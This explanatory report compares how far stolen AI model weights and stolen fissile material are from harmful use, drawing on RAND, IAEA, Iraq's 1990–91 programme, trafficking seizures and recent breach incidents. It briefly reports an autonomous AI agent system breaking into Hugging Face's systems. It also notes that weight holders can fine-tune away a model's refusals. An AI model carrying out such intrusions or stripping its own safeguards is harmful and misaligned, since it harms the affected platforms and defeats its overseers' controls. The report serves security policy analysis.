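# Stolen AI model weights and stolen nuclear material: how far each is from use

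## What is being compared?

Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Model weights are the numbers, stored as computer files, that hold what an artificial intelligence (AI) model learned in training. Both take a great deal of money and equipment to produce, and a thief who steals either avoids that expense, so the long experience of guarding nuclear material is a natural source of lessons for guarding weights. But the two may differ in how much work remains after the theft. A thief with fissile material still has to build a weapon, while a thief with weights seems to need only computers to run the model and, if it refuses to help with harmful tasks, some further training of the model.

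### Fissile material

Some atoms split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. An isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic mass) is fissile if neutrons of any speed can split it. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the fissile isotopes that matter most for weapons. Uranium-238 is far more common, but only fast neutrons can split it, and it cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction on its own.

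Nuclear material that can be used in weapons is scarce in nature. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and plutonium occurs naturally only in traces. A tonne of natural uranium therefore holds about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them takes a plant that exploits their slight difference in mass. This process is called enrichment, and uranium that contains 20 percent or more uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

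Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The operator then has to separate the plutonium chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Here, "fissile material" means highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium, the forms that a bomb-maker could use without a further enrichment plant or reactor.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for HEU, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium. The HEU figure counts only the uranium-235, so the total amount of uranium depends on the enrichment level. It is about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20 percent.

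A significant quantity is also different from a critical mass, which is the least material that will sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. The IAEA warns against confusing them, and its figures for significant quantities allow for the material that a builder would lose in conversion and manufacture. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), a short primer on the steps to a bomb, conflates the two, but it adds that skilled designers could manage with less. The significant quantity is a convention for inspectors, so a thief with somewhat less than 8 kilograms of plutonium could still be dangerous.

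The same primer calls getting the fissile material "the major technical barrier" to making a nuclear device. That explains why states guard the material so closely, and it also means that a successful thief has already got past the hardest part. The remaining work is easier than what a state faces when it starts from ore, but it could still be hard for a small group.

### Model weights

A large language model is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on text that software has turned into numbers. The weights are the adjustable quantities in that arithmetic, and training sets their values. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real continuation, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text on thousands of accelerators,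 the specialised chips used to train and run large models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

Using the finished model is called inference. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). The accelerators run these through the model's layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the same files can be used to answer any number of questions.

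Fine-tuning alters a model's weights by resuming training briefly on a much smaller set of chosen examples. It is done to change how the model behaves, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A company might fine-tune a model on legal drafting. Developers use related methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model further with different aims.

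A copy of the weights works as well as the original because the files are strings of digits, and an exact copy performs the same calculations on suitable hardware. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, describes access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense. This is true of the model but not quite of the product, because a commercial AI service also includes search tools, software for carrying out long tasks, and the staff who keep it running, none of which are in the weight files.

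Copying also changes how an owner can detect a theft. A careful inventory can reveal stolen plutonium because less remains in the store. Copying weights leaves the owner's files intact, but the transfer itself might expose the thief, since the files of leading models run to terabytes. RAND counts that size as a help to defenders. Once the files are out, however, the thief can copy them for others at almost no cost and still have the full set, whereas giving away plutonium leaves the thief with less.

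Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. These models provide most of the public evidence about what people can do with weights they hold themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, stresses that publication is irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, but it can't delete the copies people have already stored elsewhere. Likewise, nobody can recall stolen weights once a thief has passed them on.

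### Two chains from theft to harm

Set side by side, the two routes from theft to harm look like this.

| Stage | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Take enough HEU or plutonium | Copy the weight files |
| Make it work | Build an explosive device | Run the weights on accelerators |
| Lift restrictions | Nothing to lift | Remove the model's safeguards, if wanted |
| Use | Deliver the device and set it off | Apply the model to a harmful task |

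The entry "build an explosive device" covers several steps, which the Carnegie Endowment lists as designing the device, machining the nuclear parts, making or buying the non-nuclear parts, checking that everything works, and assembly. The Carnegie Endowment uses "weaponization" only for assembly, but this report uses it for all the work between having enough fissile material and having a working nuclear explosive.

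Someone who steals an AI model's weights seems to need little else to use them. RAND names only two further requirements, computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which specifies the model's operations and their order. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. With both, abuse of the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

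The claim under examination is that using stolen weights involves no intermediate step as hard as weaponization is for stolen nuclear material. If a barrier after theft is anything a thief must still overcome once they have the stolen thing, the claim is that this barrier is high for fissile material and low for model weights. RAND's figures give the claim some support, but less than they first appear to, because a price per token describes a service that is already running and leaves out what it takes to assemble the machines. Because the claim is comparative, it could be true even if running stolen weights were a serious undertaking, as long as building a bomb were a much more serious one.

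### Defence in depth, and two kinds of safeguards

The height of the barrier after theft matters because engineers protect dangerous things through defence in depth, which means using several layers so that the failure of one does not lead straight to harm. The definition that Bengio and colleagues give requires the layers to be independent, so two doors that open with the same key count as one layer. Weaponization is an unusual layer because its difficulty comes from physics and engineering rather than from guards or regulators. It remains when every fence and alarm has failed, and nobody pays to maintain it. If stolen weights have nothing like it, the layers that people build deliberately have to provide more of the protection.

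The nuclear and AI fields use the word "safeguards" for different things. IAEA safeguards are how the IAEA verifies that states keep their commitments, through nuclear material accounting, inspections, seals and surveillance. They are aimed mainly at governments that might divert their own material to weapons, and they work by detecting diversion and by deterring it through the risk of detection. They do not stop thieves; fences, locks and guards belong to a separate category called physical protection.

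Model safeguards are measures that stop an AI model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are in the service around the model, such as filters that check inputs and outputs. Nuclear safeguards, such as IAEA inspections, have almost nothing in common with model safeguards except the name, so this report uses the full name of each kind wherever a reader might confuse them.

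Neither term covers the measures that keep thieves away from the weights. RAND grades those measures on five security levels, from SL1, which should hold off amateurs, to SL5, which should hold off the most capable states. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders, that others have made no public commitment, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Hardware-bound weights would add a barrier after theft, where none exists now. They would work only inside particular authorised chips, so the files alone would be of little use to a thief.

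### The record of thefts so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. But in 2024 RAND had pointed to one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. The models came from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. News reports at the time described leaks, and the two counts may differ because a leak need not involve a break-in, though the effect on the owner is much the same.

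A year later the statement needs a qualification. No confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished model appears to have become public during 2026, but in October intruders twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other firms. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first breach was discovered on October 6 and that the second, on October 23 and 24, reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. According to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), the company confirmed that the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's bulletin, lists the unfinished model weights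 of a few customers among the data that the intruders reached.

So outsiders did gain access to somebody's weights. It is less clear whether they kept usable copies, and a customer's half-trained model is far from a leading laboratory's best one. Their aim, by 杨's account, seems to have been access tokens rather than weights. These tokens are the digital keys to other people's AI services, and criminals resell them while the victim pays the computing bill. For a thief who only wants to use a capable model, a stolen account has an advantage over stolen weights because somebody else supplies the accelerators. But the provider's filters stay in place, and the provider can cut the account off.

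Two other events of 2026 can look like weight theft but should not go on the list. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the platform, which hosts many open-weight models. The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company's early account mentions no stolen weights. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The imitator never holds the stronger model's weights and has to pay for training, an expense that a thief of weights avoids.

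The short list is less reassuring than it looks, because copying a file leaves nothing missing and a victim may never notice. An intelligence service that had obtained a leading model would also have good reason to keep quiet. The public record contains no case in which someone stole such a model and then tried to do serious harm with it. The comparison therefore has to be built from evidence about the separate steps. These include how hard it is to turn stolen fissile material into a weapon, and for whom, and how easy it is in practice to run a stolen model of the size that leading developers now train and to remove its refusals. It is also unclear whether the two processes end at comparable points, since a finished bomb needs only delivery, while a running model has so far produced only text.

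## What must someone holding stolen fissile material still do to have a weapon?

Someone holding stolen fissile material still has to assess it, convert it into a usable form, shape it into parts, make the non-nuclear parts, assemble the device and deliver it to a target. Some of this work can be done before the theft, such as making the non-nuclear parts, which contain no uranium or plutonium. Even if the whole project takes a long time, the delay after the theft can therefore be short, leaving little time to recover the material.

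### The remaining work

Someone holding stolen material must establish what it is. This may be trivial for an insider who takes a labelled container from a known store, but sellers have deceived buyers on the black market. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Moore, 2006), a sceptical review of two books on the subject, recounts how an al-Qaeda agent with no scientific training approved the purchase of reactor fuel, enriched to less than 20 percent, that sellers had passed off as weapons-usable uranium. The agent may also have fallen for "red mercury", a worthless substance that swindlers offer as a bomb ingredient.

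Someone building a weapon needs enough material as well as material of the right quality. By Moore's count, the 18 confirmed trafficking cases involving HEU or plutonium in an IAEA database at the end of 2004 total about 8.5 kilograms of HEU and less than 0.4 kilograms of plutonium, under one significant quantity of either. Nobody knows how much undetected thefts would add. A thief with too little material has to steal more, perhaps when the authorities are already alert.

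Conversion is mostly chemistry and shaping is metalworking. Plutonium is especially hazardous to handle at both stages. The non-nuclear parts require other skills, including work with explosives and electrical circuits. All of this work depends on a design. Drawings that show the general principles of the earliest bombs have been public for decades, but the detailed drawings and specifications a workshop would need to make parts have not. Moore found no sign that this had changed by 2006. Even the bomb documents Libya bought on the black market and handed over in 2003 lacked a few key parts.

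Delivery is easier for a terrorist than for an air force. A military weapon has to fit on a missile or aircraft and survive the flight, while a crude device could travel by truck or ship, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities* notes.

Thieves who took a complete weapon would skip most of this work but could face an electronic lock, which fissile material doesn't have. Many American weapons have locks that block detonation without an authorised code, and some of these locks permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

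### Why the form of the material matters

Metal is the most useful form of fissile material for a bomb-maker, but a thief may well end up with an oxide, a compound of the metal with oxygen, because the nuclear industry commonly handles uranium and plutonium in that form. Converting the oxide to metal is an extra step, though the Harvard researchers Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, do not consider it very difficult.

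Some research reactors run on HEU, but the fuel is often mixed with aluminium, which a thief would have to separate out. Bunn and Wier compare the difficulty of this separation to that of making heroin from opium poppies, which criminal groups do routinely. They cite US government data from 2004 that counted 128 research reactors or associated facilities with at least 20 kilograms of HEU each.

Once fuel has been in a reactor, it also contains fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. Spent fuel from a power reactor is so heavy and intensely radioactive that stealing it and extracting the plutonium would be extremely difficult. Spent research-reactor fuel is easier for thieves to handle because the pieces are small and most are much less radioactive.

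The IAEA quantifies these differences with "conversion time," the time needed to turn material in a given form into the finished metal parts of a nuclear explosive.

| Form of the material at the start | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks, tending to the lower end |
| Unirradiated mixtures (including mixed-oxide fuel) and scrap | 1 to 3 weeks, tending to the upper end |
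| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

The material in the last row does not meet this report's definition of fissile material, but the row shows how much time a thief saves by stealing uranium that is already highly enriched. Even metal takes a week or more, presumably because it has to be shaped.

These times are short because the IAEA assumes an unusually well-prepared holder. It assumes that all the conversion and manufacturing plants already exist, that the holder has tested the processes, and that the non-nuclear parts are finished and tested. The estimates leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant, assemble the device and do anything after that. The table therefore covers only two of the six kinds of work, conversion and shaping.

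These assumptions make sense for the IAEA, which uses the figures to decide how soon its inspectors must be able to detect missing material. It assumes that it cannot rule out the necessary capabilities in any state, whatever else it knows about that state. If it assumed a slow, clumsy opponent, its inspectors would visit too rarely. But the figures are a poor forecast for a gang with a stolen canister and no workshop, because the gang would spend nearly all its time on steps that the IAEA assumes are already finished.

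### The assessment by five former weapons designers

Five former US weapons designers wrote the best-known public study of what an outside group would face in building a weapon. *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Mark, Taylor, Eyster and colleagues, 1987) concluded that people who had never worked on nuclear weapons could build a crude device, "providing a number of requirements were adequately met". Bunn and Wier regard it as perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment, partly because experts with a range of views had to some extent negotiated its text. That may also be why both sides of the later dispute quote it.

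The first requirement is a skilled team. In the passages that Moore quotes, the designers say that the range of skills is too wide for any one person and that a team would need at least three or four members, probably more. Together they would have to understand the properties of the materials and how to work them, the behaviour of neutrons, the effects of radiation, explosives, some hydrodynamics (the physics of flowing material) and electrical circuits. They would also have to be willing to use their skills to build a weapon, which greatly reduces the number of candidates. The designers observed that these attributes differ from those of people who hijack aircraft or raid buildings.

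Mark and colleagues accepted that a group could have a device ready within about a day of obtaining the material, but only if the group had prepared carefully over a considerable period and the material arrived in the form it had prepared for. Thieves cannot always choose the form they steal, and a team that had prepared for metal but came away with oxide would lose much of its head start.

The device might still not work. The designers pointed out that even the experienced weapons laboratories sometimes found flaws in their own work. Newcomers would have far less reason for confidence.

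### The dispute over small groups

Karl-Heinz Kamp, a security analyst at Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, called it "naive" to think that terrorists could readily build a bomb. In *'Loose Nukes'*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 1996, he wrote that several countries with vast resources and expertise, including Iraq, had tried and failed. He described fissile material as "only one step" and said a group would still need specialists in physics, chemistry, metallurgy and electronics.

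Bunn and Wier answer the argument from Iraq by distinguishing between producing fissile material and building a weapon with it. Iraq spent billions of dollars trying to produce the material, which a thief would already have. They cite a 1998 report in which the US Defense Department attributed "90 percent of the overall difficulty in making a nuclear weapon" to producing the material.

This mostly answers Kamp's example, since failure at enrichment is little evidence about someone who has no need to enrich anything. But Iraq is still partly relevant. Moore notes, citing one of the books under review, that Iraqi scientists also needed several years to arrive at a workable design, and they would have had to do that work even with stolen material.

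People tend to conclude too much from the 90 percent figure. It describes a state that starts from nothing, and the evidence Bunn and Wier report for it is that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 90 percent of its budget on producing material. Money is a loose measure of difficulty. Enrichment plants are expensive because they are enormous, whereas a design problem may cost little to solve but still require people with the right skills. Even a tenth of a national programme could be far too much work for a dozen amateurs. On the other hand, the Manhattan Project had to discover a great deal that is now in textbooks, so a later builder would have less of this work to do than the 1940s budget implies. The figure is good evidence that the material is the biggest single obstacle, but it doesn't show whether a small group could manage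 the rest.

Bunn and Wier cite official assessments of whether terrorists could build a crude nuclear bomb. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, judged that a small group with no access to classified literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device". The Defense Department was more confident in a 1998 report, concluding that terrorists with fissile material could "likely" produce a device with a significant nuclear yield. In November 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) saw a real possibility that al-Qaeda could develop a crude device. These judgments carry weight because the people who made them knew the classified facts, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

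In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the US government had inexperienced physicists try to design a bomb. In 1977, a Princeton undergraduate designed one for a student paper, which the government promptly classified. Later, at the request of then-Senator Joseph Biden, the US weapons laboratories built a device whose parts, apart from the nuclear material, could all be bought legally.

Moore doubts that the student's design proves much. It probably set out broad principles, well short of engineering specifications, and it may have been wrong. The laboratories' device does show that export controls and licensing would not have kept a buyer from getting the parts. But professional weapons builders made it, so the exercise could not test how well amateurs would have done with the same parts.

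Moore's better argument is that writers on nuclear terrorism often assume a technically competent group and then ask how hard the job would be, even though competence is half the question. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 300 scientists among its members, but a RAND study that Moore quotes described many of them as second-rate. Investigators in Afghanistan recovered an al-Qaeda document on nuclear weapons that contained some fairly sophisticated passages and others that the physicist David Albright found "remarkably inaccurate or naive". It also left out many critical steps.

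Bunn and Wier accept much of this. They found no sign that either group had put together the capabilities for a bomb, and they report that al-Qaeda itself dismissed its home-grown nerve gas effort as a waste of money. But they argue that building a bomb takes few people, so a few good recruits could quickly change a group's capabilities. In 2008 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, called it fortunate that the groups with the clearest intent to use such weapons were "also the least capable of developing them", in a speech quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2009). His assessment applied to the groups of that time, and it could stop being true even though the physics of building a bomb stays the same.

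Opinions on whether terrorists could make a nuclear weapon may not rest on engineering alone. Arms Control Wonk's *Would they?* (2008) published a slightly tongue-in-cheek chart by a doctoral student, Simen Ellingsen, that plotted authors' opinions on whether terrorists would want a nuclear weapon against their opinions on whether terrorists could make one. The two were fairly strongly correlated. There is no obvious technical reason for this, although a more determined group might try harder for longer. It seems more likely that an author's general attitude to the threat influences both opinions.

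The two camps also disagree less than their tone suggests. Kamp denies that terrorists could *readily* build a bomb. Bunn and Wier say that a nuclear attack might be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but that if a sophisticated group had the material there would be "few grounds for confidence that they would be unable to use it". These views are compatible. The evidence supports Bunn and Wier's view that building a bomb is possible, and Moore's doubt that a typical group could do it. The possibility matters more to someone guarding plutonium, who cannot assume that a thief would come from a typical group.

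### One crude device or a reliable weapon

Some of the confusion arises because "weapon" can mean either a military weapon or a crude device. States want weapons that are safe to store, work on demand and fit on a missile or an aircraft. Bunn and Wier call making a single crude device that is neither safe nor reliable "the far simpler task". The time a country takes to build an arsenal is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be for a group to cause one explosion.

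Mark and colleagues made the same distinction from a weapon designer's perspective. They thought a properly equipped newcomer could build a crude device, but they ruled out small, sophisticated devices for any "fly-by-night terrorist group". Those would take long study and many experiments, and matching a modern weapon's size and weight with confidence in its performance would take at least one full nuclear test. They also warned that stealing a small amount of material would not lead to a small bomb. Designers learned to use less material only after decades of work, so a beginner would need more than an expert, which makes the theft harder.

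HEU can be used in a simpler device than plutonium can, so Bunn and Wier consider it the greater danger. But they expect that few groups could obtain HEU and build the simpler device, and that many of those groups could also build a crude plutonium one.

Lower standards help a terrorist group less than they might seem to. A state whose first device fails can find the fault and try again with more material from its own plants, but a group with one stolen batch probably has one attempt, and a failure could use up the material and expose its members. Without a trustworthy test, its leaders would be risking years of work on a device that might do little. This could deter some leaders or lead them to use the material for threats instead, but it wouldn't stop a group willing to accept a modest chance of success.

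### How the barrier varies with the holder

A state that already has the plants, the design and the non-nuclear parts faces the lowest barrier. For such a state, the IAEA's estimate of days or weeks for unirradiated material is a fair guide, though it doesn't include assembly. This kind of state would be more likely to divert material from its own stocks than to steal it.

A state-trained team would come next. Mark and colleagues imagined a hostile regime training a group at home, then sending it abroad to acquire material and build a device. The team would still have to set up equipment and work the metal abroad. Without a government's protection and backing, building a weapon would be "extremely difficult", according to *Understanding Nuclear Terrorism*, a background paper from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University.

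According to both books that Moore reviews, an independent group with money and capable recruits would need about a dozen specialists and roughly a year. Moore thinks this is too optimistic about the recruits. The year is also an average of guesses, since no such group is known to have tried with enough material. A group that starts with a stolen container and no plan would first have to find the specialists, and most such groups would probably never build a bomb.

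Beyond money and talent, much of the difference between these holders is how much of the work they did before the theft. A group that prepares can shrink the delay after the theft to almost nothing, and the US Department of Energy has planned for that case. At sites with enough material for a bomb, its rules required guards to keep intruders out, because catching them on the way out might be too late. But preparing means recruiting specialists, buying equipment and perhaps testing explosives over months or years, and each of these gives an intelligence service a chance to notice the group.

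In the most recent official study, a report to Congress, the US National Academies (2024) foresaw no imminent nuclear terrorist attack and found that materials and design expertise remain almost entirely in the hands of states. A terrorist group would therefore need a state's help, a failure of a state's controls or a state's collapse. The committee also worried that technical information now available online could encourage groups to seek nuclear material. It described detecting and recapturing stolen material as the second line of defence, after denying access. The time available to do this depends largely on what the thief had ready before the theft.

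## What has happened when someone had the material but no weapon?

There is no public case of anyone stealing enough fissile material for a bomb and then trying to build one. The closest case to what a thief would face is Iraq's attempt to divert HEU that it had bought legally. Iran, by contrast, enriched its own. Smugglers have stolen HEU and plutonium, but the known amounts were well short of what a bomb needs. In the 1960s, an American laboratory had young physicists design a bomb, but they had no material.

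### Iraq's crash programme, 1990 to 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its costly enrichment programme had produced almost no HEU. But France and the Soviet Union had supplied HEU fuel for two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the IAEA visited regularly to check that the fuel was still there. Iraq decided to divert this fuel in mid-August, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, gave the order and wanted a finished device within six months.

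Accounts differ on how much HEU there was. The full text of Albright's study, on exportcontrols.info, gives 39.5 kilograms with an average enrichment of about 84 percent, in 175 fuel elements (the units loaded into a reactor). The IAEA's account, which the UN Security Council (1997) circulated, lists about 45 kilograms enriched to 80 or 93 percent and 4.5 kilograms at 36 percent. Most of the gap at the higher enrichments comes from heavily used Soviet fuel, of which the IAEA counted 96 elements and Albright 68. Albright's lower figure is probably Iraq's own, because adding the reactors' 10 percent enriched fuel brings it to 127 kilograms of uranium, the total given in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate.

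On either count Iraq had more than one significant quantity, but not all of it was easy to use. The new and lightly used fuel would have yielded about 26 kilograms of HEU containing 22.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a little under the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. Some of that would have been lost in processing. The heavily used fuel held more, but its radioactivity would have made recovery harder and the losses greater. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* quotes the IAEA's judgment that the recovered material might have sufficed for "a single low-yield nuclear device", and Iraq said it intended to build only one.

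The plan was to recover the HEU from the fuel, enrich part of it further, turn it into metal and put it in a device that a separate group was already developing. By mid-January 1991, some of this work was far ahead of the rest.

| Step | Progress by mid-January 1991 |
|---|---|
| Recover HEU from the fuel | Plant ready, after tests with natural uranium |
| Enrich part of the HEU further | No centrifuge complete |
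| Turn the HEU into metal | Equipment largely ready |
| Finish the device | Some design problems still open |
| Fit a warhead to a missile | Design too large for the available missile |

The recovery plant had taken little more than three months to design and build. Its staff already had laboratory experience with similar work and a suitable French-built facility to house the plant. They expected to process one or two fuel elements a day and finish the new and lightly used fuel in two or three months. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that they had asked Kamel for permission to begin but never received it.

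Iraq was much less prepared to enrich the uranium further. It needed about 50 working centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, and it lacked many of the parts. The trade embargo that followed the invasion of Kuwait cut off its foreign suppliers. The IAEA called the six-month target for this part of the plan utopian. This might not have stopped the project, because Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme, said the Iraqis had also made calculations for a device using uranium below 90 percent enrichment.

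Building the weapon was the slowest part. Iraq had formally decided in 1988 to build one, with a first device due in the summer of 1991, and by its own account it was about a year behind when the crash programme began. The inspectors later concluded that Iraq could not have met Kamel's deadline, but several thought it could have finished a device by the end of 1991, perhaps as early as the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining problems. Albright calls this estimate highly uncertain. By that estimate, the whole job would have taken ten to sixteen months from the order, for a government with its own laboratories and a weapon design well under way.

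An IAEA inspector thought that Iraq could have sped up part of the work on the fuel, but Albright notes that this may have been unnecessary because the weapon itself was running late. Iraq had struggled for years to enrich uranium, yet the material would no longer have been what delayed the bomb.

A missile warhead would have taken significantly longer, because the device nearing completion was about 50% wider than the Al Hussein missile could carry. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) describes a larger missile that Iraq did not expect to have before 1993, and a hurried attempt, probably part of the crash programme, to adapt existing missiles.

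Even so, the IAEA estimated that the diversion would have saved Iraq two years. Albright's projection implies a larger saving, because he expected that Iraq's own plants would not produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb until 1995. Someone who gets hold of fissile material can therefore save years and still have many months of work left.

War ended the project before Iraq had extracted any HEU from the fuel. At most, workers had cut the ends off a few fuel elements. The bombing that began on 17 January 1991 badly damaged both the recovery plant and the building for making uranium metal. Iraq then drew up plans, some dated as late as June, to move the work to another site, but inspectors had begun arriving in May. The last of the fuel left the country in February 1994.

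### The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967

Iraq had hundreds of key staff and still had design problems to solve. In the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California tested only the design step, to find out whether a few capable people could produce a credible design without any secret information. The "Nth country" was the next country to join the nuclear powers.

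The Livermore laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. A third replaced one who left. They had to design an explosive with a militarily significant yield, such that building a few would change a small country's standing with its neighbours. They worked from published literature. To test an idea, they described an experiment in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts worked out what would have happened and told them.

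The project took about two and a half years and, by the laboratory's estimate, three person-years of effort. The physicists chose plutonium over HEU, partly because an HEU design was easier and seemed unlikely to impress anyone. They produced a detailed design on paper. The journalist Dan Stober, who interviewed participants decades later, reported that the laboratory eventually told them the design would have worked, with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

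This is strong evidence that secrecy about design is a weak barrier. The three had no experienced colleague to guide them, and far more has become public since. But they never had to obtain plutonium, shape it or build a device that worked as designed. Some of the world's best weapons designers also told them how their imaginary experiments had turned out. A real group would have to build the equipment, run the tests and interpret ambiguous results without attracting attention. The three were also not typical recruits, since Livermore had already judged them good enough to hire.

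The experiment doesn't estimate the time between a theft and a bomb. That time could be shorter than the experiment took, because a group could finish its design before the theft and a state might already have one. It could also be longer, because Livermore's team only had to design a device. Iraq had far more people, and they were trying to build a device as well as design one. They planned an extensive series of experiments on its parts to gain confidence in it without a nuclear test.

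### Seizures of smuggled material

In these cases, only smugglers stole fissile material, and none of them is known to have had any means of using it. From 1993 to the end of 2024, states voluntarily reported 4,390 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database, including 147 in 2024. Only about 350 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use. Most incidents involve radioactive sources from industry or medicine, contaminated scrap, or low-enriched uranium, none of which could produce a nuclear explosion.

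The larger seizures of weapons-usable material date mainly from the early 1990s, after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The last column below compares the uranium-235 or plutonium in each seizure with the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Seizure | Material | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, Russia, 1992 | About 1.5 kg of HEU at 90 percent | 5 percent |
| St Petersburg, 1994 | About 3 kg of HEU at 90 percent | 11 percent |
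| Munich, 1994 | 363 g of plutonium | 5 percent |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg of HEU at about 88 percent | 10 percent |
| Georgia, 2006 | About 80 g of HEU at 89 percent | 0.3 percent |

The HEU in the table totals little more than a quarter of a significant quantity. The best-known seizures since 2006, in Georgia in 2010 and Moldova in 2011, involved a few grams or tens of grams.

At Podolsk, an engineer carried small quantities of uranium out of the plant over several months. The police caught him largely by accident while pursuing his acquaintances for another theft. In Munich, the buyers were undercover agents. The sellers seem to have wanted money, and because they couldn't use the material themselves, they had to look for customers and risk arrest each time they approached a stranger.

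Bomb-sized thefts may have gone undetected or unreported, since the figures cover only what the authorities found and governments chose to report. A competent thief working for a prepared buyer would be the least likely to appear in them. Some packages may also have been samples from a larger stock. Small amounts of uranium that police seized in Germany in 1994 and in the Czech Republic in 1995 matched the Prague material closely enough to suggest a common source, and nobody has publicly established how much more of it there was.

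In 2014 the Islamic State, the armed group that had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, took about 40 kilograms of uranium compounds from a university there. According to NTI, the IAEA judged the material "low grade" and saw no significant proliferation risk. The group had territory, money and recruits, but it was no closer to a bomb because it had no way to enrich the uranium.

### Iran, 2025 to 2026

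Iran is at the other extreme from the smugglers, with a great deal of material and the staff of a large nuclear programme. It made its uranium in its own plants rather than stealing it, but its case is useful here because governments have spent years estimating how long the remaining steps would take.

In the IAEA's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. The stock would have contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA now says it cannot establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

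News reports often confuse two periods. One is the time Iran would need to enrich its uranium from 60 percent to about 90 percent, the usual level for weapons. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that enriching enough for a first device would probably take less than a week. The time was so short because most of the work comes at the start, when a plant has to process large quantities of uranium to remove most of the uranium-238. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent.

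Once Iran had the uranium, it would still need time to turn it into a weapon. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that this would take "several more months". American officials said in early 2025 that Iranian scientists were exploring a cruder design that might be ready in months, while a more advanced one would take a year or longer. In June 2025 CNN reported a US assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choice.

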